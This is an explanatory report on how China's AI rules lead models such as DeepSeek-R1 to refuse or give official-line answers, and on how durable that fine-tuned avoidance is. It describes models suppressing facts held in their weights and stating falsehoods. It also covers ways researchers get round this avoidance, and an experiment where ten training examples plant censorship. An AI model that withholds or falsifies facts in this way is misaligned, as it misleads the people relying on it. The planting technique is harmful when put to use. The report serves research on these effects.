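# What politically mandated refusals show about how deep fine-tuning goes in language models

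## The mandate, the models and what "deep" can mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A long early stage of training gives it language and facts, and later, much smaller rounds teach it to follow instructions and decline some requests. Most current methods of making these models safe rely on the later rounds, so it matters how firmly those rounds fix a model's behaviour. Outsiders usually struggle to find out, because they rarely know what a company trained its model to do.

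Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to stay within official limits on politics. In practice, these limits cover subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, the status of Taiwan and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Chinese companies train their models to comply, and many then publish the models for anyone to download. Researchers outside China can retrain these models, alter them or question them in other languages to see what happens to the political training. The models are also widely used. According to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (October 2026), people have downloaded Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, over three billion times, and Airbnb and Uber use it.

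### From pretraining to refusal

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous text collections through the model and nudges the weights so that it better predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). The model can pick up whatever those texts contain about a historical event. Next, in instruction tuning, the model trains on sample requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model produces answers, people or another program score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Post-training covers everything after pretraining. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

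A language model can leave a reader without the facts in three different ways. It can refuse, meaning that it openly declines the question, which developers normally teach it to do in post-training. It can give an official-line answer, which states the government's position as fact. Or it can simply lack the knowledge. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* documents refusals by three Chinese chatbots that were asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in detention in 2017. None gave any information, and the stock reply proposed a change of subject. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by the political scientists Pan and Xu, includes an official-line answer from a Chinese model that was asked about internet censorship. The model said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law,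 and it did not mention the Great Firewall that blocks foreign sites. Another answer they collected described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons, which alone doesn't show whether the model was ignorant or trained to evade the question.

In this report, "mandated avoidance" means refusing, deflecting or giving the official line on a topic because a state requires it of the developer. Some recent models, called reasoning models, write out their working, or reasoning trace, before the final answer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, though developers usually don't disclose the text they trained it on.

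### What the rules demand

The legal basis is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven agencies issued in July and which took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The same sentence prohibits promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. Chinese law thus puts political avoidance and much of what other countries call safety into one category. Developers plausibly train both with the same methods, though the text does not prove this.

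Article 17 requires services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Pan and Xu cite official figures showing that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. Under Article 14, a provider who discovers illegal content must stop it, report it and correct the fault by measures such as retraining the model, which the article calls "model optimization training".

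Article 2 covers only services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts research and development that isn't offered to that public. It does not require companies to build political avoidance into model files that foreigners download. The avoidance probably ends up there anyway because of the testing standard.

That standard has existed in two versions. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national committee for cybersecurity standards, turned the law into pass marks in February 2024. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), bears the number GB/T 45654-2025 and has applied since 1 November 2025. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025, therefore appeared under the earlier version. Both list 31 types of risk,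 beginning with violations of the core socialist values, and both describe the same tests of what a model produces:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | at least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions not to refuse | 500 questions | 300 | at most 5% refused |

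The 2025 version keeps the 90% mark in its main text and still says that a service should refuse only extreme or plainly provocative questions and answer all others. It moves the 95% and 5% figures into an appendix marked "for reference". It also defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing, and suggests "safety fine-tuning" as a way to improve that output. A company that relied on a filter alone would leave the raw output, which is what is tested, unchanged. The 2024 version also requires anyone building a service on a third party's model to choose one that its developer has filed with the authorities, so a company that wants Chinese customers for its model has reason to make the model itself compliant.

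### Why silence is not enough

The standard's bank of questions that a model should not refuse must cover China's political system, its image, ethnicity, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, with at least 20 questions on each. If a question from this bank is about modern Chinese history, a frank answer may harm the national image, one of the 31 risks, and so may count against the model under the content test. A refusal is safe under the content test but uses up one of the 15 refusals allowed in a sample of 300. An answer that follows the official account passes the content test without using up a refusal.

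This argument about incentives has limits. Companies write their own question banks, and the standard prescribes the subjects but not the wording, so a company could fill its history section with harmless questions about dynasties. It can also put the most sensitive topics in the bank of questions to refuse. One would therefore expect models to refuse questions on a core of forbidden subjects and give the official line on a much wider range of subjects around it. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, draws a matching distinction between censorship, which withholds information, and "information guidance", which curates the information a user receives. It also shows how broadly the legal categories are applied. In a set of sample test questions that the report attributes to the standards committee, a question about promoting democratisation in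 Taiwan falls under incitement of separatism, and one about controversial art in public places falls under subversion of state power.

Enforcement goes beyond the written minimum. A July 2024 Financial Times report, reproduced in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, quoted an employee in Hangzhou whose company failed its first audit without a clear reason, asked its competitors what to change and passed months later. Staff at firms that guide companies through the tests confirmed the limit on refusals. The Wall Street Journal reported the same week, in an article included in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, that companies submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions their models will decline, about half of them political. That is at least ten times the standard's minimum of 500.

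### Filters on the server and behaviour in the weights

A refusal on a Chinese chat website can come from the model or from separate software on the company's server that stops the exchange. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (NDSS security symposium, February 2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues mapped the server software. They wrote 80 sensitive queries with three experts on Chinese information controls, prepared each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and submitted all 240 versions to five services, five times each, in March 2025. They also decrypted the traffic between the servers and their own browser, so they could read text that a server sent but the page never displayed.

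The services block content when the query arrives, around the web search, and while the answer is streaming out. Blocks on outgoing answers show that a filter can withhold an answer the model has already produced. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the filter withdrew it and the page then showed only a content-security warning. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the withdrawn answers were on average almost as long as complete ones.

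Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 queries at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. These counts exclude refusals that the models wrote, so Doubao's low figure does not mean that it answers freely. Four of the services blocked the same incoming queries in all five runs, as a fixed rule would. Blocks on outgoing text varied between runs because they depend on what the model writes. Only 29 of the 349 affected queries were blocked every time.

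Ablove and colleagues note that the open-source equivalents of these models do not include the filters. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, state that a restriction in the server software applies only to the provider's own service, while a restriction in the weights is present in every copy of the model. Only behaviour that comes from the weights is evidence about fine-tuning. A test on a company's website measures the filter and the model together, and a test through a programming interface may do the same. The clean way to test the model alone is to run the downloaded weights on one's own machines.

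### A natural experiment, with flaws

The Chinese mandate resembles a natural experiment, in which something outside the researcher's control determines who receives a treatment, and the researcher compares those who receive it with those who don't. A government imposes the requirement, rather than a laboratory acting on its own view of what a good assistant does. Models from other countries, whose developers face no such rule, provide a comparison. The facts at issue are public, so anyone can check whether an answer about 1989 is true, false or evasive. Such checks are much harder for questions of taste or values.

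The resemblance is imperfect even on outside origin. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud division both helped draft the 2025 standard that their own models are tested against.

Pan and Xu have made the broadest comparison of models by country of origin. They drew 145 questions from events the Chinese government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had individually blocked. They put the questions to four Chinese and five American models, in most cases asking each question in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

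Pan and Xu then tested other explanations for the gap. If Chinese training text alone produced it, a model should refuse far more in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. If weaker technology or different customers produced the gap, it should also appear on harmless subjects, yet it shrank considerably on the 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the mildest of the Chinese models, was a version from before the Interim Measures took effect. Pan and Xu call this only suggestive, since ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it. They warn that the study is observational, covers models at single points in time and "does not establish a causal linkage" between regulation and refusal.

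Their measurements also show why refusals need to be treated separately from false answers. BaiChuan refused most often, but its answers were completely inaccurate only about 8% of the time, within the 6% to 10% range of the American models. DeepSeek refused much less often than BaiChuan and was completely inaccurate about 22% of the time. Which of the two ranks as more restricted therefore depends on whether refusals or false answers are counted. The refusal count is also slightly imprecise. Pan and Xu detected refusals by searching short answers for key phrases such as "I do not know", so some professed ignorance is counted as refusal.

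Liu and colleagues found that the overall gap between Chinese and American models depends on which models are compared. They therefore compared each model with itself, giving it the same political task set in China, in a foreign country or in a fictional place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. General caution cannot explain this, since only the place differs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not show which stage of development produced the behaviour.

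That gap in the evidence matters most for a study of fine-tuning. Chinese models differ from American ones in their pretraining text as well as their post-training, and text alone can shift a model's political answers. Fortune (2026) described an experiment in which 6,400 state-scripted news items led an American open-weight model to give the more Beijing-friendly answer nearly 80% of the time. The mandate also covers pretraining directly. The standard requires providers to filter all training data and to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes the political risks. If an official-line answer persists through every later alteration, the reason may be deep fine-tuning or pretraining text that contained almost no other view.

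Outsiders also don't know how much political training a developer applied. They can measure how many examples it takes to remove a behaviour, say a few thousand, but they can't compare that with the number used to train it. One thousand examples, for instance, would be a tenth of the original training if the developer had used ten thousand, but ten times the original if it had used one hundred.

The choice of questions introduces a further, avoidable error. Models answer with some randomness. Suppose a model declines each of 100 questions half the time, and a researcher asks each question once and keeps the 50 or so that it declined. If the researcher asked those again, the unchanged model would decline about 25. An alteration that had no effect would therefore seem to have halved the refusal rate. Pan and Xu avoid this by taking their questions from outside sources and repeating them many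 times. Studies that collect questions because a particular model fails them need an unaltered copy of that model as a control.

These weaknesses undermine the claim that regulation caused the behaviour more than claims about how durable the behaviour is. Testing durability means comparing a model with an altered copy of itself, so the country of origin is the same on both sides. It is still uncertain whether fine-tuning produced the behaviour at all.

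### Four meanings of "deep"

People who call trained behaviour deep or shallow can mean different things, and evidence for one meaning is often mistaken for evidence for another. Four questions, each with its own test, distinguish these meanings.

- **Does the behaviour survive further training?** The test is to continue training the downloaded weights and ask the same questions again. The new training may aim to undo the avoidance, or it may concern something unrelated, such as mathematics. Loss under unrelated training would be the stronger sign of fragility, because nobody was trying to cause it.
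- **Does it hold when the question changes form?** Here the weights stay as they are and the wording changes, through translation, paraphrase or a different kind of task. A model that refuses a question in one phrasing and answers it in another has learned something narrower than the topic. Liu and colleagues found that the models with the highest refusal rates were not the hardest to get around, so frequency is a poor guide to this.
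- **Can someone remove it without damage to other abilities?** If the avoidance depends on a separable part of the model's computation, an editor can take it out and the model will score as before on general tests. If it is entangled with the rest, removal will cost something elsewhere. The result depends on having measured the other abilities before and after.
- **Was the knowledge itself removed?** A model may have lost the facts, or never had them, or it may hold what this reference calls suppressed knowledge: facts that it can state under some conditions but withholds or contradicts under ordinary questioning.

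The answers can differ. A refusal might persist however the question is reworded, yet disappear after brief retraining. A model might also stop refusing altogether but still give official-line answers, in which case counting only refusals would make it look free of its political training.

Evidence on the question about knowledge is also lopsided. If a model states a fact that the prompt did not supply, the fact is in the weights, but if it doesn't, the fact may be missing or the researcher may not have found the conditions that bring it out. Retraining makes the evidence harder to interpret, because examples that teach a model to answer questions about Tiananmen usually contain the facts about Tiananmen. A model that then answers correctly may have already known the answer or may have learned it from the examples. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by asking about facts absent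 from the examples.

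## DeepSeek-R1: the missing reasoning trace

DeepSeek-R1 normally writes a reasoning trace between an opening and a closing marker, then answers. When asked about Chinese politics, it usually writes the closing marker straight after the opening one, then gives a stock response. R1 left the trace empty for both a question about the background of Taiwan's independence movement and one about the significance of Tiananmen Square. It answered the first with a paragraph stating that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, and the second with a two-sentence apology.

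Both examples come from *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), which used the published weights. The reasoning trace was still missing, so its absence doesn't depend on the filters on DeepSeek's servers. Researchers call this behavior thought suppression.

### Ten thousand questions that R1 avoids

Naseh and colleagues wanted questions that a model would avoid only for political reasons. An existing public set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics was unsuitable because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of them. Many of the prompts were requests for something harmful in any country.

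They therefore built their own set. They derived 96 categories of sensitive subject from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but were archived by the media organisation China Digital Times. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on these subjects, and the researchers filtered two collections of about 85 million posts each, from Twitter and Reddit, for questions by real people. They discarded every prompt that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as harmful. They then gave the rest to R1 and kept those it censored, counting both refusals and stock pro-government answers as censorship. This left 10,030 English prompts.

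R1 gave the official line in 97.3% of its responses to these prompts and refused in the other 2.7%. A study that counted only refusals would have recorded R1 as answering nearly all the prompts. The proportions fit the incentives that China's testing standard creates.

The percentages describe the make-up of R1's censored responses, not how often R1 censors, because the last step kept only the prompts that R1 censored. The questions GPT-4o wrote allow a rough estimate of that rate. They make up 10.3% of the final set, or about 1,030, so nearly nine in ten of the original 1,164 passed both filters.

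In a separate test, GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories, 2,880 in all, and the researchers counted R1's response to every one. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 categories, and more than 90% of them in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign that ended in famine around 1960. Because nobody had selected these questions for R1's failures, chance variation can't have inflated the rates. The rates apply only to direct questions on sensitive subjects, since R1 showed no censorship when the researchers asked it to summarise or translate texts on the same subjects.

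### Does the empty trace cause the refusal?

The empty trace could cause the refusal, or something else could cause both. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined this question in a 70-billion-parameter relative of R1. DeepSeek made that model by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on answers from its own models, a method called distillation.

The researchers assembled 300 responses, balanced between refusals and other answers, and checked how well an empty trace predicted a refusal. They found that 96% of refusals had an empty trace (recall of 0.96), and 60% of the responses with an empty trace were refusals (precision of 0.60). If the set held 150 of each kind, about 144 refusals and 96 other answers had an empty trace. An empty trace is therefore weak evidence that a refusal will follow, since random guessing would reach a precision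 of about 0.50 in a balanced set.

Some of those 96 answers were still political avoidance. Rager and colleagues read through responses and found empty traces before longer answers that matched official Chinese positions, as well as before harmless answers of three sentences or fewer. The precision is therefore low partly because only refusals were counted. An empty trace should predict mandated avoidance as a whole rather better, though the short harmless answers show that it isn't specific to politics.

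To test whether an empty reasoning trace causes refusals, the researchers imposed one on each of 100 harmless questions that the model normally answered, on subjects such as cookie recipes and quantum computers. The model refused three, including one about types of tea. An empty trace is therefore not enough to produce a refusal, and the subject of the question must also matter.

A finer measurement suggested that the empty trace has some effect. A model scores every candidate token before picking one. Rager and colleagues subtracted the score for "Okay" from the score for "Sorry" at the start of the answer, and found that the difference was 3.43 times as large after an empty trace as after a full one. They interpret this as a push towards refusal. That holds only if "Sorry" scored higher than "Okay" in both conditions, because if it scored lower in both, the same ratio would mean a push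 away from refusal.

*Steering the CensorShip* (2025) adds a comparison with harmful requests, using three smaller distilled models built on Alibaba's Qwen. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Prompts | Trace skipped | Refused | Refused with trace skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,455 politically sensitive | 74.8% | 43.6% | 41.6% |
| 513 harmful | 2.9% | 25.7% | 2.5% |
| 500 harmless | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

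DeepSeek-R1 gave no reasoning trace in about 95% of its refusals on political prompts, compared with about 10% of its refusals on harmful ones. Harmfulness wouldn't explain this difference, though some of the political prompts may also have been harmful, because refusals on plainly harmful prompts rarely lacked a trace.

Across the three models, between 33% and 44% of the political prompts produced an empty trace but no refusal. These prompts tended to concern challenges to Chinese sovereignty, and the answers often followed the government's position. Refusals were more common for questions about controversial historical events and criticism of leaders.

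All of these results come from distilled models, and studies disagree on how much of R1's behaviour such models inherited. Naseh and colleagues ran the opposite intervention on R1 itself and found that R1 answered 97.86% of the censored prompts once it had begun to reason.

Removing the trace from harmless questions almost never produced a refusal, while restoring it on political questions nearly always ended the avoidance. So an empty trace doesn't cause avoidance by itself, but the avoidance seldom persists without one. Reasoning may not explain the whole effect, since starting a trace from outside also changes the text that the model is continuing. "Answered" here means only that R1 neither refused nor gave a set answer, not that its answer was accurate.

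R1 suppresses at least some facts that are stored in its weights. Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, found that R1 usually keeps forbidden topics out of its trace. But once a trace on the 1989 protests had begun, the trace included the protesters' demands, the declaration of martial law and the heavy casualties, none of which the question had mentioned.

### Traces that mention what the answer omits

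*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) reports that R1 rarely omitted its reasoning trace. In February and March 2025, the researchers sent 646 Mandarin prompts to R1 through DeepSeek's own API, each asking for a comment on a topic from articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. Only 12 prompts produced neither a trace nor an answer. In every other case the trace contained at least one word from the topic, but in 72 cases (11.1%) the answer contained none. Most of those 72 involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. This did not happen with any of the 20 comparison topics unrelated to Chinese politics.

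Qiu and colleagues conclude that R1 often reasons about sensitive content and then leaves it out of the answer, but their measure supports this less firmly than it may seem. They divided the number of topic words in the answer by the number in the trace, so a score of zero means the answer dropped those words entirely. But a trace often begins by restating the question, so it could have matched the topic "VPN" merely by noting that the user had asked about VPNs. The score also ignores the answer's stance. An answer on Taiwan that repeats Beijing's position and uses the word "Taiwan" scores well, although Naseh and colleagues would count it as censored.

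To find out what R1's answers lacked, Qiu and colleagues gave each trace to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have written. Words that often appeared in V3's version but not in R1's included "government", "data" and "transparency". The researchers chose this method because they believed that R1 passes its trace to a base model, which writes the answer, but R1 writes both itself. V3's output therefore shows how a different model responds to the trace, which isn't necessarily what R1 withheld. The missing words also included "dimension", "suggestion" and "improve", which suggest that V3 may sometimes have reviewed the trace as a piece of writing.

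Naseh and colleagues found much more censorship than Qiu and colleagues, and the choice of prompts explains this better than the choice of model or language. Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 prompts were all ones that R1 had already censored, whereas Qiu and colleagues' 646 included many on the economy, technology and the environment that there was no evident reason to censor. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the earlier study used distilled models, but its main figures come from the full R1. Language is also an unlikely explanation, since R1 censored nearly all of the 10,030 prompts in Chinese translation too.

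Whether R1 shows a reasoning trace may also depend on how it is accessed. In a note on R1's download page, DeepSeek says that the R1 models tend to skip reasoning on "certain queries" and advises operators to make every response begin with a trace. If DeepSeek's own interface did this in early 2025, it would have shown traces for questions on which the model skips them when run without this step. The same model can therefore either close its trace at once or write one and leave some of its contents out of the answer.

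DeepSeek's servers may also have blocked or replaced some answers. Four of the 12 blocked prompts returned the error "Content Exists Risk". *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) attributes the same error to DeepSeek's content filter, which rejected five purely financial questions about the company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. DeepSeek's own technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a review system on the official service that can retract a conversation if it breaches standards that include "local policies". If the interface replaced a retracted answer with a stock message, that message would contain none of the topic's words and would score zero. Some of the 72 cases may therefore come from the server rather than the weights.

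### A memorised response or a policy

DeepSeek's training may have taught R1 a fixed response to certain questions, which it produces before any reasoning begins. Or it may have taught R1 a policy on certain subjects, which its reasoning also follows. A policy would mean the training goes deeper, because it should hold even when something prevents the fixed response from starting.

If R1 had learned a policy, its traces should reflect that policy, for instance by noting that a subject is sensitive or stating the official view. Starting a trace should then change little. If R1 had only memorised a response, starting a trace should remove the avoidance. The 97.86% result strongly favours memorisation. The wording does too, since the R1 refusal that Naseh and colleagues print opens with the same words as one that Rager and colleagues print from a distilled model.

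Reasoning doesn't always remove the avoidance. R1 censored 215 of the 10,030 prompts, and in 202 of those cases it wrote a full reasoning trace before declining.

The plainest example of a policy comes from another Chinese model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Naseh and colleagues gave it the same 10,030 prompts and saw only 13 clear refusals, mostly about Tiananmen. In one, the trace contains the dates of the protests, the crackdown and the deaths, followed by a conclusion that the model can't discuss politically sensitive matters and a plan to answer without specific numbers. The 72 cases from Qiu and colleagues would be similar if the traces contained facts and R1 itself wrote the answers, but counting topic words can't establish either.

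On this evidence, most of R1's responses to direct political questions are memorised, and about 2% come from something closer to a policy. The second figure is probably too low, because a reasoned answer that gave the facts but softened them would have been counted as a full answer.

R1 may have memorised the response, but its ability to detect when to give it is much more general. It has to distinguish political questions from harmless ones before it closes the trace, and it did so for thousands of questions from Reddit and Twitter, few of which can have been in its training data.

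### How training could have produced the habit

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a scoring rule that is one possible explanation for the empty traces. In the final round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek judged helpfulness on the final answer alone but judged harmlessness on the whole response, including the trace. A trace that recounted the Tiananmen killings could therefore lower the model's reward even if the answer was cautious, while an empty trace carried no such risk. This explanation assumes that DeepSeek's safety guidelines covered politics, which is plausible given the "local policies" standard on its official service.

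The other feature is the fine-tuning data from the previous round. About 200,000 of the roughly 800,000 examples were unrelated to reasoning, and DeepSeek took some of these from V3's training data. Examples for simple queries, such as greetings, contained no reasoning trace. If the examples without a trace included political questions with set answers, R1 would have learned to answer such questions immediately, as it would a greeting. That would also explain why Rager and colleagues found empty traces before short harmless answers.

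When Naseh and colleagues tested V3 on the 10,030 prompts, it gave official-line answers to 12.9% and refused 0.5%. These prompts were selected because R1 had censored them, which makes V3 look milder by comparison. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that R1's own training strengthened any censorship it inherited from V3.

The distilled models help distinguish between the two explanations. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning other models on the same 800,000 examples, which it had collected before the harmlessness scoring began. The 70B model and the three Qwen-based ones still skipped their traces on political questions, which suggests that the examples alone can cause the skipping. But Naseh and colleagues tested the same distilled models on their own prompts and found almost no skipping.

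## Distillation: what R1's students inherited

DeepSeek released six distilled models, or students, alongside R1. Outsiders can use them to check whether political avoidance passes from a teacher model to the models trained on its text. Four students started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two from Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek fine-tuned each student on the same examples for two to three passes.

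### What the examples contained

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the collection held 804,745 examples. Of these, 395,285 were mathematics, 211,129 were code, and about 20,500 were science and logic. The remaining 177,812 were general requests, such as creative writing, role play and open-ended questions, mostly in Chinese and English. Any political questions were probably in this group, which made up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the text because its examples were short.

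Calling the six smaller models R1's "students" is slightly misleading, because DeepSeek trained them and R1 on the same collection of examples. The reasoning examples in it came from an unfinished version of R1. Only R1 then went through a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, and only the last 400 of those rewarded general helpfulness and harmlessness. Any avoidance that the six models share with R1 therefore points to the examples as the source, rather than to those last 400 steps.

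### Four measurements that disagree

Naseh and colleagues gave the students all 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. The six students censored between 0.15% (the 70B Llama) and 0.30% (the 32B Qwen) of them, or 15 to 30 prompts each. DeepSeek-V3's combined rate on the same prompts was 13.4%, more than 40 times that of any student.

Most of the students' few censored responses concerned the Tiananmen massacre. In nearly all the censored responses, the student wrote some reasoning, not always coherent, and then refused, which R1 rarely did. In one case, the reasoning consisted of a short self-introduction as DeepSeek-R1, and the refusal matched R1's stock refusal word for word. A Qwen or Llama model is unlikely to have produced that sentence on its own. Naseh and colleagues think it is plausible that some of the training examples were censored, but they leave the question open.

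Rager and colleagues got a very different result with the 70B Llama student. They had the model list subjects it should avoid, then write six requests about each, and counted a subject as refused if the model failed on at least half. The student refused subjects in every category of Chinese politics that the researchers compared, including human rights, censorship and the Covid-19 pandemic. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned to make the student, refused none of these categories. This is the best evidence that DeepSeek's examples passed on the avoidance, because the two models differ by DeepSeek's fine-tuning. However, this kind of search can only show that refusals exist, not how common they are.

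The Qwen students in *Steering the CensorShip* often avoided politically sensitive prompts. The 1.5B model left its reasoning trace empty on 60% of them, and the 7B and 32B models did so on about 75%. Refusal rates rose with size, from 25% for the 1.5B model to 32% for the 7B and 44% for the 32B.

For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wanted models that state falsehoods about Chinese politics, so that they could test methods for drawing out the truth. They tried the 70B Llama student in early experiments but dropped it because it stated falsehoods at a "significantly lower rate" than R1. They give no figure for the difference.

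| Prompts | Students tested | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,030 that R1 had censored | all six | refusals and stock pro-government answers | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| 1,455 on sensitive Chinese topics | Qwen 1.5B, 7B and 32B | phrases of refusal | 25% to 44% |
| six per subject, written by the model | Llama 70B | failure on at least half | refusals in every Chinese political category |
| questions on censored topics | Llama 70B | false statements | fewer than R1, no figure |

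### Why the results differ

The widest gap is between the first two rows, and randomness in the models' answers doesn't explain it. Both groups of researchers used the same randomness setting and tested the 1.5B, 7B and 32B Qwen students.

The choice of prompts explains at most part of the gap. The 1,455 prompts appear to include the public collection that Naseh and colleagues had rejected because it contained too many harmful requests, so some of the refusals in the second row were probably ordinary safety refusals. But the same students produced empty traces on only 2% to 5% of plainly harmful prompts, so harmfulness can't explain a rate of 60% or more on political ones.

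Wording might also matter. Nine in ten of the prompts in the first row were posts from Reddit and Twitter, and a plainly worded question may trigger censorship more easily than a rambling post. But about 1,030 of the prompts were plain questions written by GPT-4o. Even if all 30 of the 32B student's censored responses were to those questions, its censorship rate on them would be about 3%.

Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and stock responses, so they may have counted answers that presented the official position in other words as uncensored. But this scoring could not have hidden enough refusals to explain why the 32B student refused 44% of the prompts in one study and almost none in the other.

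That leaves the chat template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's question before the model receives it. In *Steering the CensorShip*, the template ended with the marker that opens the reasoning trace and nothing after it, so the model could close the trace at once. The first token after that marker determines whether these models reason, because one kind of line break ends the trace and another begins the reasoning. If the software that Naseh and colleagues used for the students supplied the second kind, as DeepSeek advises, the students had no chance to skip the reasoning.

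The form of the few censored responses fits this explanation. All 15 from the 70B student followed a written trace, as did 23 of the 30 from the 32B student. R1 skipped its traces, so it must have run without such a template, but the students were run separately. Nobody appears to have tried the same prompts with both templates, so the explanation remains a guess, though it would be easy to test.

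If the guess is right, the students' rates should be compared with the 2.14% that R1 still censored once the researchers had started its reasoning for it, rather than with R1's near-total avoidance of these prompts. The students would then have censored between a seventh and a fourteenth as much as R1. That difference could come from R1's last steps of reinforcement learning, which the students never had, but no experiment has isolated those steps.

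The 70B student's low rate of falsehoods is compatible with its many refusals, because a refusal states nothing false and Casademunt and colleagues separate out refusals before checking facts in their main experiment. They suggest that the student was more truthful possibly because it started from an uncensored Llama model. The counts from Naseh and colleagues weakly support this explanation. The 70B Llama student censored half as many prompts as the 32B Qwen student, but the 8B Llama and 7B Qwen students censored nearly the same share, at 0.25% and 0.29%.

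I put most weight on the comparison between Llama-3.3-70B before and after DeepSeek's training, and on the stock sentence that a student model reproduced word for word. Both indicate that the training examples contained some mandated avoidance. It is much less certain how often that avoidance appears in a student's answers.

### Ten examples about Taiwan

Naseh and colleagues also produced the behaviour deliberately, to see how many censored responses the training data must contain to cause it. They took 1,000 reasoning examples from earlier research and added some of R1's censored responses to questions about Taiwan. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture for five passes, then asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers.

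With ten added examples, the student censored 82% of the 200 new questions. With thirty, which made up 2.9% of the mixture, it censored 95.5%.

The kind of example mattered more than the variety. The researchers reached the 82% figure with ten randomly chosen official-line answers. Ten that covered different aspects of the subject raised the rate only to 84.5%. When the researchers instead used the same one-sentence refusal in every example, the rate reached 98.5%. They suggest that a fixed sentence is easier to memorise. A developer who wants a model to avoid a subject reliably can therefore do so more easily with refusals than with official-line answers, although China's testing standard limits how many refusals a service may give.

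The training also affected questions unrelated to Taiwan. As the number of added examples grew, the student censored more questions from ten other political categories. It also answered more questions in biology, chemistry and physics without any reasoning trace, though those answers weren't necessarily wrong.

Performance on general tests changed little. The student trained on the 1,000 examples alone scored 16.7% on the AIME mathematics competition and 41.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The student trained with thirty added Taiwan examples scored 20.0% and 43.4%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, every student trained with Taiwan examples scored lower than the one trained without them, and the score with thirty examples was 81.2%, compared with 84.6% without any. But the drop was as large with one added example as with thirty, so chance differences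 between training runs probably explain it better than the political content does.

The main weakness of the experiment is the choice of student. Alibaba had already post-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under the same Chinese rules, so the model may have learned the avoidance before the experiment began. Its predecessor, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, refused so many political questions that its refusals were used to choose the prompts for one public prompt set. The ten examples may therefore have strengthened an existing habit instead of teaching a new one. Likewise, the spread to other political topics could be either generalisation from Taiwan or the return of a wider habit.

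Repeating the experiment on a model without Chinese post-training would settle this. DeepSeek's 70B Llama student is the closest existing test, and it acquired refusals that its starting model lacked. Outsiders don't know how many political examples that took. If 1% of DeepSeek's distillation data were political, that would be about 8,000 examples.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The avoidance might also have reached the students through the mathematics and code, without any political examples. Since 2025, researchers have found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated text, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A teacher model told to love cats writes sequences of random numbers, and the researchers discard any output that contains anything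 else. A student trained on the numbers becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits as well.

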